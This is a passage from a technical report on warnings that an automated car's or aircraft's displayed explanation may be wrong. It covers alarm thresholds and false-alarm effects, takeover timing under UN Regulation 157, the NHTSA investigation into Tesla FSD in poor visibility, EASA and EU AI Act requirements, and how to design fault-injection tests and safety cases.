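The best of the three thresholds is different in each cost column. With a separation of d between the two averages, the exact optimum for this detector is

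threshold = d/2 + (1/d) ln[(1 − p) F / (p M)]

For M = 20 and p = 1%, the optimum is 1.89. If a weather service reports fog on the route and p rises to 20%, the optimum falls to 0.61. A car could therefore warn on weaker evidence when it already has a reason to expect fog.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, and reducing both takes a better detector. Priyadershi and Frtunikj measured how well the difference in wording separates unsafe paths from safe ones, independently of any threshold. The explanation for an unsafe path changed more than the explanation for a safe one 87% of the time under the lightest noise, but only 68% of the time under the heaviest. Chance would give 50%.

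The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the system responds. Marking a sentence "not confirmed" distracts the driver for only a moment, whereas needless hard braking on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision. A car should therefore have a much lower probability threshold for marking an explanation as doubtful than for braking.

Automatic corrections can also make things worse. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested filters that clean up noisy images. Where noise had shifted the path severely, the filters reduced the average deviation by 9.8 metres on the study's scale, but in mild cases they increased it by 7.9 metres. Some of this difference may be a statistical artefact, because they sorted cases by the size of the original deviation, and extreme values tend to become less extreme on any second run. Still, the filters had no significant benefit overall, so a car that applied them at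 every alarm would gain little.

### What frequent false alarms do to people

False alarms weaken people's responses to later true alarms, an effect missed by a calculation that counts each false alarm as a separate nuisance. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. The others tended to respond to all alarms or none.

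If drivers behaved the same way, the most sensitive setting would be the worst. With the fog detector's threshold at 1, the system catches 93 of every 100 bad cases, but only 5.6% of its alarms are true, so drivers would act on about five of the 93. At a threshold of 2, the system catches 69 and drivers would act on about 16. At 3, it catches only 31, but 70% of its alarms are true and drivers would act on about 22. Real drivers may respond more often, since they can look at the road when an alarm sounds and a crash is worse than a wrong answer in a laboratory. In cockpits, false terrain alerts caused by satellite spoofing have also made some crews less likely to act on alerts.

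In *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings*, Meyer (2004) distinguishes compliance with a warning system, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance on it, which is refraining from action while it is silent. A driver who brakes on hearing "Brake now" is complying, while one who reads a tablet because no warning has appeared is relying on the system.

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had people do a tracking task while an imperfect aid watched for system failures. As one might expect, an aid that often missed failures mainly reduced reliance. An aid prone to false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance, and it harmed overall performance more. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, since an unneeded alarm interrupts people while a missed fault may pass without consequences.

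An alarm's silence can also be dangerous if drivers rely on it too much. When 1% of cases are bad, the alarm in the first table is silent in 9,515 of 10,000 cases, and 21 of those are bad. A driver who trusts the silence is right 99.8% of the time, compared with 99% for a driver who has no alarm and assumes everything is fine. The alarm reduces the risk in the silent cases by about four-fifths, provided the driver watches the road as carefully as before. If the driver looks away for longer because the car has a fog warning, some or all of that benefit disappears.

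Overall accuracy hides these problems. Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, combined 35 results from 20 studies and estimated that an aid with a reliability below about 70% was worse than none. Designers sometimes use 70% as a rule of thumb. When 1% of cases are bad, the alarm above gives the correct signal 96% of the time, but five out of six of its alarms are false, so meeting the 70% threshold is little evidence that drivers would respond to it.

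### Alarms that state how likely the problem is

A graded alarm gives people more information without discarding weak evidence. Instead of one alarm at a threshold of 2, the fog detector could show a caution for scores between 2 and 3 and an urgent alarm above 3. Per 10,000 cases with 1% bad, this gives:

| Signal | Bad cases | False alarms | Share that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm, score above 2 | 69 | 225 | 23% |
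| Caution, score 2 to 3 | 38 | 212 | 15% |
| Urgent alarm, score above 3 | 31 | 13 | 70% |

Both designs flag the same 69 bad cases. With the graded design, a driver could look up at a caution and brake at an urgent alarm, and would keep trusting urgent alarms because so few are false.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested this idea in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*. People did a tracking task and judged whether four displayed numbers indicated a signal. An automatic monitor indicated how likely a signal was, using either colours or synthetic speech. The graded alarms could improve how people divided their attention between the two tasks, and did not necessarily add to their mental load. The heartbeat display described earlier gives some further support because it left drivers more time before a collision, although it showed visibility rather than the probability of a fault.

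Adding more warning levels does not always help, since most people who saw the strip of coloured lights described earlier could make out only three levels. A busy driver can probably use no more than a normal state and two levels of warning. The choice of colour or sound needs to depend on urgency as well as likelihood. A probable fault in a parking camera can wait, but a 10% chance that the front camera has lost a vehicle 60 metres ahead needs an immediate warning.

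### The time budget

A warning has to appear early enough for the remaining steps to fit before a collision. The system must recognise the degradation and announce it, the driver must react, and the car must slow down. If t is the time before the brakes act, v the speed and a the deceleration, the distance needed to stop is

v t + v² / 2a

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) in fog with 100 metres of visibility covers the visible stretch of road in 3.3 seconds. If the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car travels 45 metres before braking and 64 metres while braking, or 109 metres in total. It cannot stop before hitting a stationary vehicle that comes into view at 100 metres, even with an immediate warning.

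Delays inside the system make this much worse. Suppose the software needs half a second to recognise the danger and another half second to announce it:

| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| System recognises the danger | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| System announces it | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Driver reacts | 1.5 s | 45 m |
| Car brakes to a stop | 4.3 s | 64 m |
| **Total** | **6.8 s** | **139 m** |

The car would hit the stationary vehicle at about 41 km/h if the warning came immediately, and at about 84 km/h if it came a second later. On a wet road, where the car might decelerate at only 5 metres per second squared, the driver's reaction and braking alone would take 135 metres.

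The warning must therefore come as the car enters the fog, before there is any obstacle to detect. If the car slows to 24 metres per second (86 km/h) straight away, its stopping distance with a 1.5-second reaction falls to 77 metres, which leaves 23 metres to spare. Slowing to that speed at a gentle 2 metres per second squared takes three seconds and 81 metres, so a car that waited for an obstacle to appear would have too little road left to slow gently and then stop.

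The system should therefore base its warning on a comparison between how far its camera can see and the distance it needs to stop, so that it can warn even on an empty road. If it monitors only whether it is still tracking a vehicle, it will warn when the vehicle disappears, if at all. In the example, it should withdraw "road ahead clear" as soon as the camera's range falls below the stopping distance, unless another sensor can check the road.

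### Takeover times and the rule for automated lane keeping

The 1.5-second reaction time in this calculation suits a driver who is already watching the road, but drivers who have handed over control usually need longer. In the heartbeat experiment, they took more than two seconds on average to first steer or brake after the request to take over, and a car at 30 metres per second travels more than 60 metres in that time. Regaining full control may take even longer, since the driver may still be working out what is wrong when they first steer or brake.

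Drivers tend to take longer to resume control from an automated car when nothing seems urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control on a motorway without any emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and were slower if they had been doing another task. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), an analysis of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, found that people took over faster on average in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. Takeovers were also faster after requests with sound or vibration than after purely visual requests or no request.

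A short average response time in an emergency experiment is a poor basis for timing a warning about fog. People in those experiments respond quickly partly because they can see a crash coming, whereas a driver entering fog may see nothing alarming. The slowest drivers matter more than the average, because the car must be designed for them too.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets minimum times for cars with automated lane keeping. These systems drive the car on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h. Since January 2023, it has allowed up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes on its own to reach a safe stopping place.

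When such a system can no longer continue, it issues a transition demand, which is a request for the driver to take over. The required sequence is:

| Time from the start of the demand | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Show a visual signal, add sound or vibration, and shut off films and other activities on its built-in displays |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalate the demand and add vibration or another signal the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary |
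| 10 s at the earliest | Begin a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver has not responded |

In a minimum risk manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

At 30 metres per second, a car travels 300 metres in the ten seconds and another 112.5 metres while braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared. The total is more than four times the visible road in the fog example. The rule can still work because the system must keep driving safely while it waits for the driver. It may operate only at speeds that suit its sensors and the conditions, including the weather, and it must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed it uses. A compliant car in fog with 100 metres of visibility should therefore be slowing down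 before the driver responds.

Ten seconds is well above the first reaction times in the heartbeat experiment, but shorter than the slowest takeover in Eriksson and Stanton's. The minimum risk manoeuvre is there for drivers who need more time.

The regulation treats bad weather as an "unplanned event", for which the car must issue the demand "upon detection". The time limits therefore run from when the system detects the fog, not from when the fog begins to affect the camera. A system that took five seconds to detect fog would still meet the four-second and ten-second limits, even though the car would have travelled 150 metres without a warning. In principle, the duty to choose a safe speed also applies during this period, but the car can hardly adapt to fog it has not detected. For fog, the detection delay may matter more than any of the timings in the table.

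### Stopping a warning from flickering

A warning that follows every reading will flicker, because fog comes in patches and a detector's score fluctuates even when the fog is steady. Requiring several bad readings in a row reduces the flicker but delays the warning.

Suppose a fog check runs twenty times a second with 78.7% recall and a 4.1% false alarm rate per reading, and its errors are independent.

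| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect fog | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bad reading | About 1 second | 0.06 s | 2 m |
| Three in a row | About 13 minutes | 0.25 s | 7 m |
| Five in a row | About 125 hours | 0.54 s | 16 m |

Assuming that the readings are independent makes the gains look enormous. But if the detector misreads a white lorry in one frame, it will probably misread it in the next twenty, so five readings in a quarter of a second are hardly more informative than one. A designer has to measure how long false readings last on real roads and set the waiting time accordingly.

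That wait must also fit into the time budget. The software for the 737 MAX's "AOA DISAGREE" message waited until the two sensors had differed for ten seconds. The driver in the original fog example has only five seconds to start braking, so a car with the same delay would warn the driver after the crash.

Using different thresholds to start and end a warning, known as hysteresis, also prevents flickering. If a warning starts when the camera's range falls below 110 metres and ends as soon as it rises above that, a range that varies between 105 and 115 metres will switch the warning on and off repeatedly. If the warning ends only after the range has stayed above 140 metres for ten seconds, it stays on throughout. It sometimes remains on for a few seconds after the road has cleared, but this is usually the less serious error.

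A demand for the driver to act needs a stricter rule. Under the United Nations regulation, a transition demand ends only when someone deactivates the system or the minimum risk manoeuvre begins, even if the weather improves before then. During the demand, taking hold of the steering wheel deactivates the system only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by checking where the driver is looking. Steering firmly enough to override the system also deactivates it. After a minimum risk manoeuvre, the driver cannot switch the system on again until the next engine start.

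In the fog messages proposed earlier, a mild caution likewise clears by itself, while an instruction to brake stays until the driver responds.

### The Tesla investigation

The best-documented case of late visibility warnings involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver remains responsible. It perceives the road ahead only through cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded.

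On 17 October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened investigation PE24031 into about 2.4 million vehicles (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). Four reported crashes prompted the investigation. When NHTSA closed this first stage on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured.

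The closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, as in the fog example.

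The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. According to IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), a Chinese news report, a Model Y in Arizona hit a 71-year-old pedestrian who had got out to help direct traffic after an earlier accident in sun glare. Tesla submitted its report on the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. It later estimated that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed.

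Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The nine crashes also don't show how often the warning works, because crash reports would omit most false alarms, as well as drives on which FSD detected fog in time and the driver took over.

On the day it closed the first stage, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. In its opening summary, NHTSA extends the concern to the updated detection software as well as the original, and lists six more recent incidents that may be related. It did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

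### The intervals NHTSA asked for

On 2 July 2026, the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (NHTSA, 2026). Several of them divide the time before a crash much as the time budget above does.

| Interval requested | Stage it measures |
|---|---|
| From when an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises reduced visibility | Recognition |
| From recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage | Decision |
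| From first detection until any alert to the driver | Announcement |
| From the alert until the system disengages | Time for the driver to take over |
| From the last visibility alert until the crash | Time the driver actually had |

The answers would show which stage failed. If FSD detected the glare early but alerted the driver late, a lower alert threshold could help. If it never detected the glare, Tesla would need a better detector or another sensor.

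NHTSA also asked for the confidence value that triggers each alert, and for the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses for two versions of the detection software. It asked what Tesla had done to reduce false detections and the needless braking they cause, and whether this had increased misses. With those counts and the monthly mileage it requested, the agency could work out how often an alert is right on real roads.

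In 2024, Tesla made its "FSD Degraded" alert less noticeable by changing it from red to yellow and removing its chime. NHTSA asked why, and whether Tesla had studied the effect on drivers. If the alert had often been false, making it quieter could have preserved drivers' trust in louder alerts. But drivers who aren't looking at the display, even if they are watching the road, are more likely to miss a silent yellow message.

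Tesla says publicly that FSD copes well with poor visibility. During an April 2025 earnings call, it announced a "direct photon-counting" technique that it said eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA's letter quotes a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and one by the company that it can drive in "whiteout conditions". The agency asked whether such claims are accurate and whether they imply more capability than the system has. Tesla's website also states, in smaller print, that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. But a driver who believes that FSD works in all conditions has less reason to be wary when no alert appears.

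IT之家 reports that the pedestrian's family settled with Tesla in June 2026 on undisclosed terms, and that Tesla says it has updated its camera hardware and improved its software. Tesla's answers to NHTSA were due on 12 August 2026. As of 5 December 2026, no reply appears to be public, and Tesla does not appear to have announced a recall over this issue.

NHTSA took a milder view of unexpected braking, a false-alarm problem. On the same day as its letter, it closed a 2022 inquiry into such braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). This fits the assumption that a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm. The closure doesn't show that false alarms are harmless, since an inquiry into braking hazards would not measure how many drivers had stopped taking the car's warnings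 seriously.

EA26002 concerns warnings that the cameras cannot see properly, not warnings that an explanation may be wrong, and NHTSA has not accused Tesla of giving false reasons. The part most relevant to explanations is a request for reconstructions of what the car's screen would have shown just before each crash. The screen displays the vehicles and people that FSD has detected, so it counts as an explanation here. If FSD never detected the vehicle ahead, the screen probably showed an empty lane, and a driver who received no alert had no sign that the display was wrong.

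## What safety rules require and how to test a warning

Like the Tesla investigation, safety rules rarely address whether the reasons a system displays are correct. Most require the system to monitor its inputs or its decisions.

### The European aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has some of the most specific guidance on explanations. Its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), sets objectives for companies seeking approval for a system that assists people or works alongside them. The paper describes itself as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, so the objectives are not law, but companies can use them to prepare for certification. Six of the objectives directly concern reliability warnings.

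| Objective | What the company should provide | Suggested means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | An indication of confidence in the output | None |
| EXP-05 | A monitor that checks whether inputs stay within the system's design conditions | None |
| EXP-07 | A monitor that checks whether confidence in the output meets a set level | Compute the confidence and include it in explanations as needed |
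| EXP-17 | Valid explanations for outputs that matter to the user's task | None |
| EXP-18 | Training and instructions for responding to these monitors | None |
| EXP-19 | Timely information about unsafe operating conditions | None |

Suppose a camera system helps a pilot line up with a runway and displays "On centreline: both runway edges visible".

EXP-04 and EXP-07 concern the output, which here is the aircraft's position relative to the runway. If the company follows the suggested means for EXP-07, the display might read "On centreline: both runway edges visible (97%)". A pilot could easily assume that the 97% also applies to the stated reason, the visible edges. But the network might be using the centre lights, and would then give the same position with the edges hidden. In that case, the 97% could be a calibrated confidence in the position even though the stated reason is wrong.

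EXP-05 calls for a check on both the range and the distribution of the inputs. A range check will not detect mist, since every pixel still has a permitted brightness. A distribution check may detect it if low-contrast images were rare in the training data. Neither is likely to detect that a mechanic has refitted a camera two degrees off its axis, because its pictures look ordinary. The company's definition of the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work, can also prevent a warning. If the domain includes mist, the monitor should not warn about mist, even on an approach where it hides the runway edges.

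EXP-17 is the only one of the six about whether the explanation is right. EASA asks the company to "ensure the validity of the specified explanation" but suggests no way to do so. It does suggest means of compliance for the other objectives on explanation quality, EXP-11 to EXP-16, which cover clarity, relevance, level of detail and timing. Most of the objectives in the table, however, have the same gap as EXP-17. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a framework with its own processes because EASA does not specify which tools to use.

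EXP-17 also doesn't specify whether a valid explanation has to be true, faithful or both. Asking pilots whether the explanations seem right measures only plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued. A better test would be to mask the runway edges in the image. If the sentence still describes both edges as visible, it is false. If the position doesn't change, the edges probably weren't the reason for it.

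EXP-18 matters because a marked sentence is useless to a pilot who doesn't know what to do about it. If the display changes to "runway edges not confirmed" at 300 feet, the pilot needs to know already whether to continue on other instruments or abandon the landing. EXP-19 comes closest to requiring a reliability warning, since the information has to arrive in time for corrective action. But it applies to unsafe operating conditions, so it probably doesn't cover a wrong reason given for a safe landing.

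EASA sees no benefit in explaining a decision in real time when the situation is time-critical. This supports the fog messages proposed earlier, which drop every explanation in such situations and show "Brake now". The suggestion that people who trust a system may accept explanations with fewer details is more doubtful. In the simulator study by Omeiza and colleagues, general terms hid perception errors from at least one passenger, so a system that shortened its explanations as trust grew could remove the details that would let an experienced user catch a mistake.

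### The 2025 proposal

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment. The main change from the concept paper, which is advice, is in legal status. EASA's summary of the proposal describes detailed specifications on trustworthy AI as part of a regulatory framework. The specifications cover assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them.

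Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, quotes EASA as saying the proposal addresses uncertain results and data from outside the intended domain. The proposal would also prevent certified systems from learning while in operation. This would make testing more useful, because the model that passed would stay the same until the company made a controlled update. In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warns that a system at the limits of its domain may invent an answer "without disclosing this to the end user".

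The proposal was not yet final on 10 September 2026. Comments had closed in March, and EASA had yet to respond to them (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal, which EASA planned to issue in 2026, is meant to connect the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). Industry is writing its own standard, ED-324, with a target date of December 2026 (*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, 2026).

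EASA (2026) put a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper out for comment from June to August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which the user may be remote or absent. Safety cannot depend on a warning when there is no user to receive it.

### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system professionally, which excludes private motorists. The instructions for use must describe foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy, which for a camera would include fog. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

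Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to notice anomalies, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it. An operator could use these powers after a reliability warning. Neither article explicitly requires a live warning that an explanation may be wrong.

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026 through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products covered by the safety laws in section A of the Act's Annex I.

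Cars and aircraft are in section B of that annex, so Articles 13 and 14 do not apply to them directly. Instead, the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes vehicle and aviation rules. Articles 2 and 3 of the amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* state this duty for AI safety components in aviation, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to the same requirements.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, explains that AI used solely for purposes such as user assistance no longer qualifies unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A manufacturer might argue that a program that only writes explanations is user assistance. Whether the program qualifies would then depend on what people do when an explanation is false. If a driver doesn't brake because the program wrongly reports "road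 ahead clear", the error is dangerous even though the program doesn't control the car.

### Other texts

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, published by the US standards agency NIST, addresses the problem more directly. Under its "knowledge limits" principle, a system operates only in the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its output. A bird classifier can reach its limits when someone gives it a picture of an apple or a picture of a bird that is too blurred. A separate principle, "explanation accuracy", requires the explanation to reflect the system's actual reason or process. The principles are voluntary, and they don't require a warning when a sensor fault makes the explanation inaccurate.

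Rule 25.1322, which has closely matching US and European versions, governs cockpit alerts in large aeroplanes. An alert must help the crew identify the abnormal condition and decide what to do, if anything. Warnings and cautions must get the crew's attention through at least two senses, so a silent yellow message like Tesla's "FSD Degraded" would not be enough for a cockpit caution. Designers must also minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts.

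The same rule requires an alert to stop when the condition that triggered it no longer exists. The stall warning on Air France 447 stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the warning's input had become invalid. A test based on this rule should therefore include a case where the alert loses its sensor input.

For cars, ISO 21448, the standard on performance limits, sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. It aims to reduce hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this standard and the functional-safety standard ISO 26262 to AI in road vehicles, and addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs as well as by faults. It focuses on vehicle behaviour, so a false dashboard message matters mainly if it changes what the driver does.

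IEEE 7001 (2021) defines levels of transparency for different groups of people. At a middle level for users, someone can ask the system why it just did something and immediately get a brief answer. The standard's definition of transparency requires information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the action, which rules out an explanation that misstates the system's actual reason. The standard is less specific about a system that gives its actual reason but has a broken sensor.

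| Text | Binding? | Sensors and inputs | Outputs | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance | No | Monitor inputs | State and monitor confidence | Ensure validity |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | **Yes**, from December 2027 or August 2028, but only indirectly for cars and aircraft | Disclose circumstances that may reduce accuracy | Enable people to interpret, override and stop | Disclose what the system can provide to explain outputs |
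| NIST principles | No | Operate only in design conditions | Require enough confidence | Reflect the actual reason or process |
| Rule 25.1322 | **Yes**, for approval of large aeroplanes | Alert crew to abnormal system conditions | Make the needed action clear | No specific duty |
| ISO 21448 | No | Address performance limits | Reduce hazardous behaviour | No specific duty |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | Address faults and unsuitable data | Reduce inadequate AI outputs | No specific duty to drivers |
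| IEEE 7001 | No | No specific duty | No specific duty | Be honest and relevant to causes |

Companies often follow the voluntary standards anyway, since customers and regulators may ask for them. UN Regulation 157 is binding where countries apply it, but its timing rules cover control of the car. A company that wants to show its explanations are reliable will therefore have to design much of the evidence itself. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) offers some help, since it covers ways to evaluate explanations as part of a system's overall testing.

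### Building the test

Fault injection means creating a fault on purpose and recording what the system does. In a simulator, engineers can remove an object from the camera's view or add an offset to the radar. On a track, they can unplug a sensor, tilt it or cover the lens with a film that scatters light. For the car in fog, the procedure could run as follows:

1. List the faults and degradations, with their severities. Include a lost signal, a frozen value, an offset, slow drift, late data, fog, glare and dirt, and combinations such as a misaligned radar in fog.
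2. Record a drive without the fault, then repeat it with the fault. Vary the moment at which it begins.
3. Compare each displayed sentence with the true state of the road. Mask or replace the inputs it cites to test whether it is faithful.
4. Record whether a reliability warning appeared, which sentence it marked and when.
5. Put people in the car or simulator and record what they did.

The paired drives in step 2 show whether the fault made the explanation wrong. Without them, a tester would blame the fog for an explanation that was already unfaithful on a clear day. They also show when the explanation first became wrong, which may be long after the fault began. If an offset in the radar grows slowly, the explanation "no vehicle in lane" may stay true for a minute before it becomes false.

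A log of one run might look like this:

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Fog hides the vehicle and "road ahead clear" becomes false | 0.0 s |
| Software detects the loss of view | 0.6 s |
| "Brake now. No view ahead." appears | 1.0 s |
| Driver brakes | 2.9 s |
| Last moment at which braking avoids a crash | 5.0 s |

The driver had 2.1 seconds to spare. A warning that appeared at 4.5 seconds would have left only half a second, so the test should count it as missed. The testers need to set this deadline before the runs, because afterwards they may be tempted to extend it to include a few late warnings.

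EASA also wants a record of the monitors' output in normal service, detailed enough to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. A company could use the same log format for tests and real trips. The log should include the exact text on the display, so that no one has to reconstruct the screen after a crash, as the US agency has asked Tesla to do.

Runs in which the detector works are only part of the test.

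| Type of run | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable fault that makes the explanation wrong | Dense fog | Missed and late warnings |
| Undetected fault | Offset just below the alarm threshold | What people do when the display is wrong and silent |
| Fault in the warning system | Camera sends no image to the fog detector | Whether the display reveals that the check has stopped |
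| Harmless fault | Dead rear camera on a forward manoeuvre | Needless marks on a correct explanation |
| No fault | Clear road, white lorry, dusk | False alarms |

Leaving out undetected faults can make a system look better than it is. Suppose engineers inject 400 faults that make the explanation wrong. The detector catches 360 of them, and the car displays a timely warning for 351. That is 97.5% of the detected faults but only about 88% of all the faults. Engineers can produce an undetected fault by choosing one below the alarm threshold or by switching off the detector.

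Test participants should not be expecting a fault. If every second drive contains one, they will watch the road more closely than a commuter who has had no warning for six months. A better design gives everyone several ordinary drives, then gives some participants one fault and others none. To calculate appropriate reliance as defined earlier, the team also needs drives on which the system is right.

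### How many trials are enough

Suppose the true chance of a missed warning is p in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If this is below 5%, a clean result would be surprising for a system with that miss rate. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives the upper limit on p with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

No missed warnings in 300 trials supports a miss rate below about 1% (the calculated limit is 0.99%). For n trials with no misses, the limit is approximately 3/n.

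| Independent trials | Missed warnings | Miss rate with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | Below 4.9% |
| 300 | 0 | Below 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | Below 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | Below 0.1% |

After one miss, a team would need 473 trials in total, with no further misses, to support a limit of 1%. The team should set this rule before testing starts, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it keeps testing until the result looks good enough.

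The result applies only to the faults in the test, in the proportions tested, so it doesn't cover kinds of fault that nobody anticipated. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 60 each of fog, glare, dirt, radar offset and slow drift. The limit of 1% holds for that mixture, but for each kind of fault alone it is 4.9%. If nearly all the faults on real roads are slow drift, the miss rate could be close to 4.9%.

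Independence is also easy to overstate. Playing the same foggy video 300 times gives one trial's worth of evidence about fog, apart from any randomness in the software. Ten trials by each of 30 drivers are better, but some drivers are consistently slower than others. With m trials per person and a correlation of ρ between one person's results, the effective number of trials is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

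For n = 300, m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the effective sample size is about 107, so a test with no failures supports an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate instead of 1%.

False alarms need a similar calculation based on driving time. If they occur at random and a car drives for 300 hours in varied conditions without one, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one per 100 hours. Someone who drives an hour a day could still get three or four a year, which may be acceptable for a message on the display but not for hard braking.

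Testing every combination of conditions takes a very large number of trials. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes EASA's request for evidence that testing leaves no safety gaps in the design domain, and suggests dividing the domain into small blocks. Five conditions, such as fog density, sun angle, rain, speed and dirt on the lens, with four levels each, give 1,024 blocks, and running 300 trials in each would take 307,200 trials. A simulator may be able to run that many trials of the software, but no study could run that many with people. A practical plan is to run a very large number of trials on the detector and to test people on each distinct kind of warning.

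### From test results to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence.

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) sets out claims about a digital twin, a computer model of UK airspace in which AI agents direct air traffic. One claim is that the agents can explain their plans with enough accuracy and fidelity. The evidence includes logs of the agents' behaviour and displays of their plans in a format familiar to air traffic controllers. For EXP-17, the framework relies on human controllers' assessments of the agents' planning.

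Controllers are well placed to judge whether a plan is sensible, but they cannot tell from the display alone whether the agent is following it. A reviewer could use the logs to check whether the agent's later instructions match the plan it showed. Even a good match would not prove that the plan caused the instructions, as the experiments with AutoVLA showed for driving.

A safety case for the car's fog warning might include these claims:

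| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the listed faults in time | Fault injection in a simulator and on a track | A fault outside the list |
| It withdraws every sentence that depends on the failed sensor | Paired drives with and without the sensor | An update that changes which inputs the text uses |
| Drivers understand the warning and act in time | Trials with ordinary drivers | Participants who expected a fault |
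| False alarms are too rare to make drivers ignore the warning | Fault-free drives and logs from real trips | Frequent false alarms after sale |
| An undetected fault does not lead to a crash | Tests with the detector switched off | A cause that disables the backup sensor too |

The results also show where an improvement would help most. Suppose that 90% of drivers brake in time when the car warns them, compared with 40% when it doesn't, and that the car misses 1% of the faults. The share of faults that end badly is then

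0.99 × 10% + 0.01 × 60% = 10.5%

Cutting missed warnings from 1% to 0.1% would lower this only to about 10%. Raising the share of warned drivers who brake in time from 90% to 95% would lower it to 5.6%. If the wording or timing of the message is what keeps drivers from braking in time, a manufacturer could work for years on a better detector with very little benefit.

The uncertainty in the human trials also affects the safety case. If 54 of 60 warned drivers brake in time, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 80% to 95%. A cautious argument would use 80%, which means about 20% of warned drivers would not brake in time. A claim that the warning works 99% of the time covers only the equipment and doesn't show that the driver is safe.

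### When a warning cannot count as protection

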